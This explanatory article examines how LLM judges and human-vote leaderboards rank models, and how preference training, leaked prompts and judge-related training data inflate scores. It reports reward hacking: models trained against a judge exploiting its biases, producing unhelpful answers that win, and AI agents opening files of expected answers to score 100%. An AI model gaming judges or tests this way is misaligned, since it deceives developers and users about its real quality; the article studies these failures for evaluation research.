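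Arena denied favouring any company. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, under rules that have been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September, it added a filter for voters with abnormal patterns and started marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release.

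These problems don't change the broad ranking, because a bonus of 10 or 20 points won't lift a weak model above one that leads it by 150. But a bonus that size could decide the order of the leading models, so human votes are least dependable as a reference for the same close comparisons that are hardest for LLM judges. The evidence of private testing also comes from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the 2024 rankings used in the benchmarks' best-known correlations.

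### Good writers are good judges, by one judge's standard

Liu, Liu and Cohan also examined whether the models that write the best answers are the best at judging them. They tested 15 models, using GPT-4o as the standard for both abilities. A model's writing score was how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a baseline's. Its judging score was how well its choices between pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's κ.

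The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard's prompts, 0.94 on WildBench's and 0.839 on AlpacaEval's. The high figures depend on a filter that removed every pair for which GPT-4o's preference changed when the answers swapped places. The filter discarded about half of the Arena-Hard pairs, and without it the correlation was 0.793. Correlations were generally lower when weaker models replaced GPT-4o as the standard.

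GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so the correlation between them isn't evidence that GPT-4o judges correctly. Suppose GPT-4o overrated long, heavily formatted answers. A model with the same bias would write such answers and also prefer them as a judge. It would rank high on both lists, and the correlation would be high even though the standard was wrong. General ability could produce the same pattern without any shared bias, since a model that understands a programming problem can both solve it and recognise a correct solution. The correlation shows that GPT-4o applies its preferences consistently, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

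Comparing the models with an outside standard is a better test. Liu, Liu and Cohan built a benchmark, AlignEval, from 2,671 of the filtered pairs, and it ranks models only by how well they judge. Across 23 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled votes was 0.856 with GPT-4o's verdicts as the answer key and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Judging ability therefore helps predict how much people will like a model's answers, though less well than the 0.971 suggests. The choice of answer key also affected the ranking. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second under GPT-4o's key, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under Claude's.

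## What happens when models are trained towards a judge's preferences

Developers use LLM judges to build models as well as to test them. They can use a judge to label training data, and they can use its scores to choose which version of a model to release. Both uses move the model towards answers the judge prefers, whether because they are good or because they match the judge's biases. The model's score on a benchmark with a similar judge can then rise faster than the quality of its answers.

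### Training and selection

In preference training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and training makes the better one more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five answers per prompt and had a small ranking model, PairRM, choose the best and the worst. Their method, also called SimPO, adjusts the model to raise this value across all the pairs:

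sigmoid(β × (L of the chosen answer − L of the rejected answer) − γ)

L is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of strengths. PairRM's choices are the only information about quality used in training, so if PairRM tends to choose answers with more headings, the model learns to write headings whether or not they help. Fitting the preferences more closely doesn't guarantee better results. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose at first and then fell.

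Reinforcement learning uses the judge more directly. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge grades each one, and training makes the answers with above-average grades more probable. Over hundreds of rounds, even a small bias in the grades can have a large effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge so researchers can study how models learn to exploit them.

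Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect without any further training. Suppose a version's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal to the judge's biases, and that the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. The share of a score advantage that comes from quality is then, on average:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

Early in development, versions of a model might have a standard deviation of 4 points in quality and 2 in appeal. Quality's share of the variance is then 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, so a version that scores five points above average should be four points better in quality. If the standard deviation in quality later shrinks to 1 point while appeal's stays at 2, the share falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and a version that scores five points above average should be only one point better.

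### SimPO and the 70-billion-parameter Llama

After SimPO training, Llama 3 8B beat Llama 3 70B on length-controlled AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard or either WildBench metric. The last column of the table shows how much of the original gap between the two models the training closed, using scores from Meng and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B with SimPO | 70B | Gap closed |
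|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 26.0 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 223% |
| WB-Reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Arena-Hard version 0.1 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 61% |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 56% |

A lead on one judged benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a small model has overtaken a large one. AlpacaEval's easier tasks may explain much of the difference. Meng and colleagues also compared settings for their method by AlpacaEval win rate, so selection may have contributed too.

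The improvement may still be real. The model gained on all four measures and, according to Lin and colleagues, in every WildBench task category. It didn't win on AlpacaEval by writing more, since its answers averaged 1,825 characters, compared with 1,899 before training and 1,919 for the 70B model. But GPT-4 Turbo was the judge each time, so some of the gains could come from qualities it overrates.

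Human voters have rated another SimPO model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. SimPO training raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 72.4%, far above GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0%. On Chatbot Arena, it moved from 36th place to 25th and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Voters evidently liked the new answers better too, but they still preferred many other models.

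### DRIFT and GPT-4o

In *DRIFT*, training raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score from 55.08 to 59.27, almost equal to GPT-4o's, though the model wrote longer answers than GPT-4o. Its average answer grew by 16% during training, from 3,683 characters to 4,275.

Its AlpacaEval results suggest that answer length explains part of the improvement. The plain win rate rose by 12.3 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 3.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model with the same training, the plain rate rose by 2.8 points and the length-controlled rate fell by 2.6.

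Length alone can't explain the scores, though. Another 14-billion-parameter version averaged 5,333 characters per answer and scored 57.59, down from 58.37 one training round earlier, when its answers averaged 4,528 characters. Separating the two effects would require comparing answers of similar length or collecting blind votes from people.

On WildBench's chess-style ratings, GPT-4o leads the Qwen model by 1,257 points to 1,219, which implies it would win about 55% of their comparisons. But GPT-4o's rating started from its Chatbot Arena rating, so some of its lead may come from human votes on other prompts.

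GPT-4, the usual WildBench judge, had also scored the answers in the training dataset. *DRIFT* kept the rejected answers as examples to avoid, while the model wrote its own preferred answers. A near tie under a GPT-4 judge is therefore weaker evidence of equal usefulness than one under an unrelated judge.

### Small judges that imitate a stronger one

Liu and colleagues studied this kind of training in a controlled setting, where they treated the grades of the open model gpt-oss-120b as correct. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades. Some of these small judges gave a grade immediately, while others, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, reasoned first.

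The small judges then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. During training, both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The table gives each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training, measured as Krippendorff's α multiplied by 100.

| Small judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's grades late in training |
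|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

In every case, the small judge's own grades climbed towards the maximum. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gpt-oss-120b's grades but didn't prevent it. Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted which judge would train a model well, since the 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table and the model trained with it still avoided the fall.

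Higher grades from gpt-oss-120b didn't guarantee better answers, however. An 8-billion-parameter model in the study reached a win rate of about 90% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard version 2 with answers that did not serve the user. The advantage of reasoning judges therefore holds only when another language model grades the answers.

### Leaked prompts

A benchmark score can also lose meaning when the benchmark's prompts enter the training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common ways this happens. Web crawlers collect published benchmarks, and users paste benchmark questions into chatbots whose logs later become training data. Leaked prompts can help a model even without an answer key, because a judge can rank answers to them during training.

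Simple searches miss most near copies. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with several training datasets. One dataset contained exact copies of only two prompts (0.25%), but it contained near matches, confirmed by a language model, for about 109 (13.6%). Many AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests, so some of these matches may be coincidences.

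*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked 12,999 training prompts for overlap with five benchmarks, including Arena-Hard version 2, and removed 27, none of which matched Arena-Hard. The check looked for exact copies or shared wording, so it could have missed a thorough paraphrase.

A small amount of leaked data can cover a noticeable part of a benchmark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports removing 20,671 samples that made up only 0.09% of the data for the later stages of training but matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The paper points out that developers also use benchmarks to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, so leaked questions can lead them to keep a worse model.

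### When the judge is related to the training data

A model can benefit from a judge's preferences without having seen any benchmark prompts if the judge, or a closely related model, wrote its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and then had the three original models judge the trained copies against each other.

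For each student, the preference leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the win rate from the other student's teacher:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The score is the average of this excess for the two students. On Arena-Hard it was 28.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If their students were equally good, each judge would have preferred its own student about 64% of the time.

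The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Llama was −1.5%. The score measures only how the two judges differ, so it doesn't show that they were fair. If both overrated the same style, the bias would cancel out.

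The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, so self-preference through recognition doesn't fully explain this effect. A small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style control on Arena-Hard would remove only the part of this effect that comes from length and markdown.

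Leakage also depends on how a model learns from its teacher. Imitating the teacher's answers produced an average leakage score of 23.6%, while training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers produced 5.2%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing.

The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena. Such a small shift in three related models can't establish how much leakage distorts real rankings.

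### Held-out prompts and outside judges

Benchmark designers usually protect against leakage by keeping some prompts private, and Lin and colleagues reserved part of WildChat for this purpose. Held-out examples also show when a developer has tuned a system too closely to a small test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

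If a model learns to exploit a bias that affects a judge's scores on every prompt, testing it on new prompts with the same judge won't reveal the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested it on medical prompts from outside the training set. GPT-4o mini's score on these prompts rose to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't used in training, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

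A developer who chose the checkpoint by GPT-4o mini's score would have kept training well past the peak. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Ignoring half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 31.2% and 67.5%, but finding the peak requires regular grading by a judge that costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

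*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used three outside judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. On medical prompts, the share of these criteria that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

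Even outside judges can miss a decline if they use the same rubric as the training judge. When the panel followed the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

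About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised errors or padding. Most of WildBench's checklist for the G20 essay also concerns what the essay includes. Its judge can consider other qualities, which may limit the problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test WildBench.

Some gains remain under this kind of check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scored its system's answers with two judges from other model families, which saw a reference answer but not the training rubric. Both judges also found an improvement. The reference answer makes this a stronger test than a general rating from another judge.

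### Reading answers and using checkable tasks

In the study by Liu and colleagues, reading about 100 of the unhelpful answers exposed the problem, which the held-out prompts and the stronger judge had missed. A small sample is enough to find a common problem. If 5% of answers share an obvious fault, 100 random answers will include at least one of them 99.4% of the time, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to 63%. Subtle errors are harder to catch this way because the reader needs to know the subject.

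Tasks with checkable answers avoid the judge's preferences, but scores on them can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports early tests in which AI agents could open files containing the expected answers. Runs that exploited this scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Checkable tasks also measure only part of what users want. In *RSI Arena*, for example, scores on competition mathematics did not predict people's votes.
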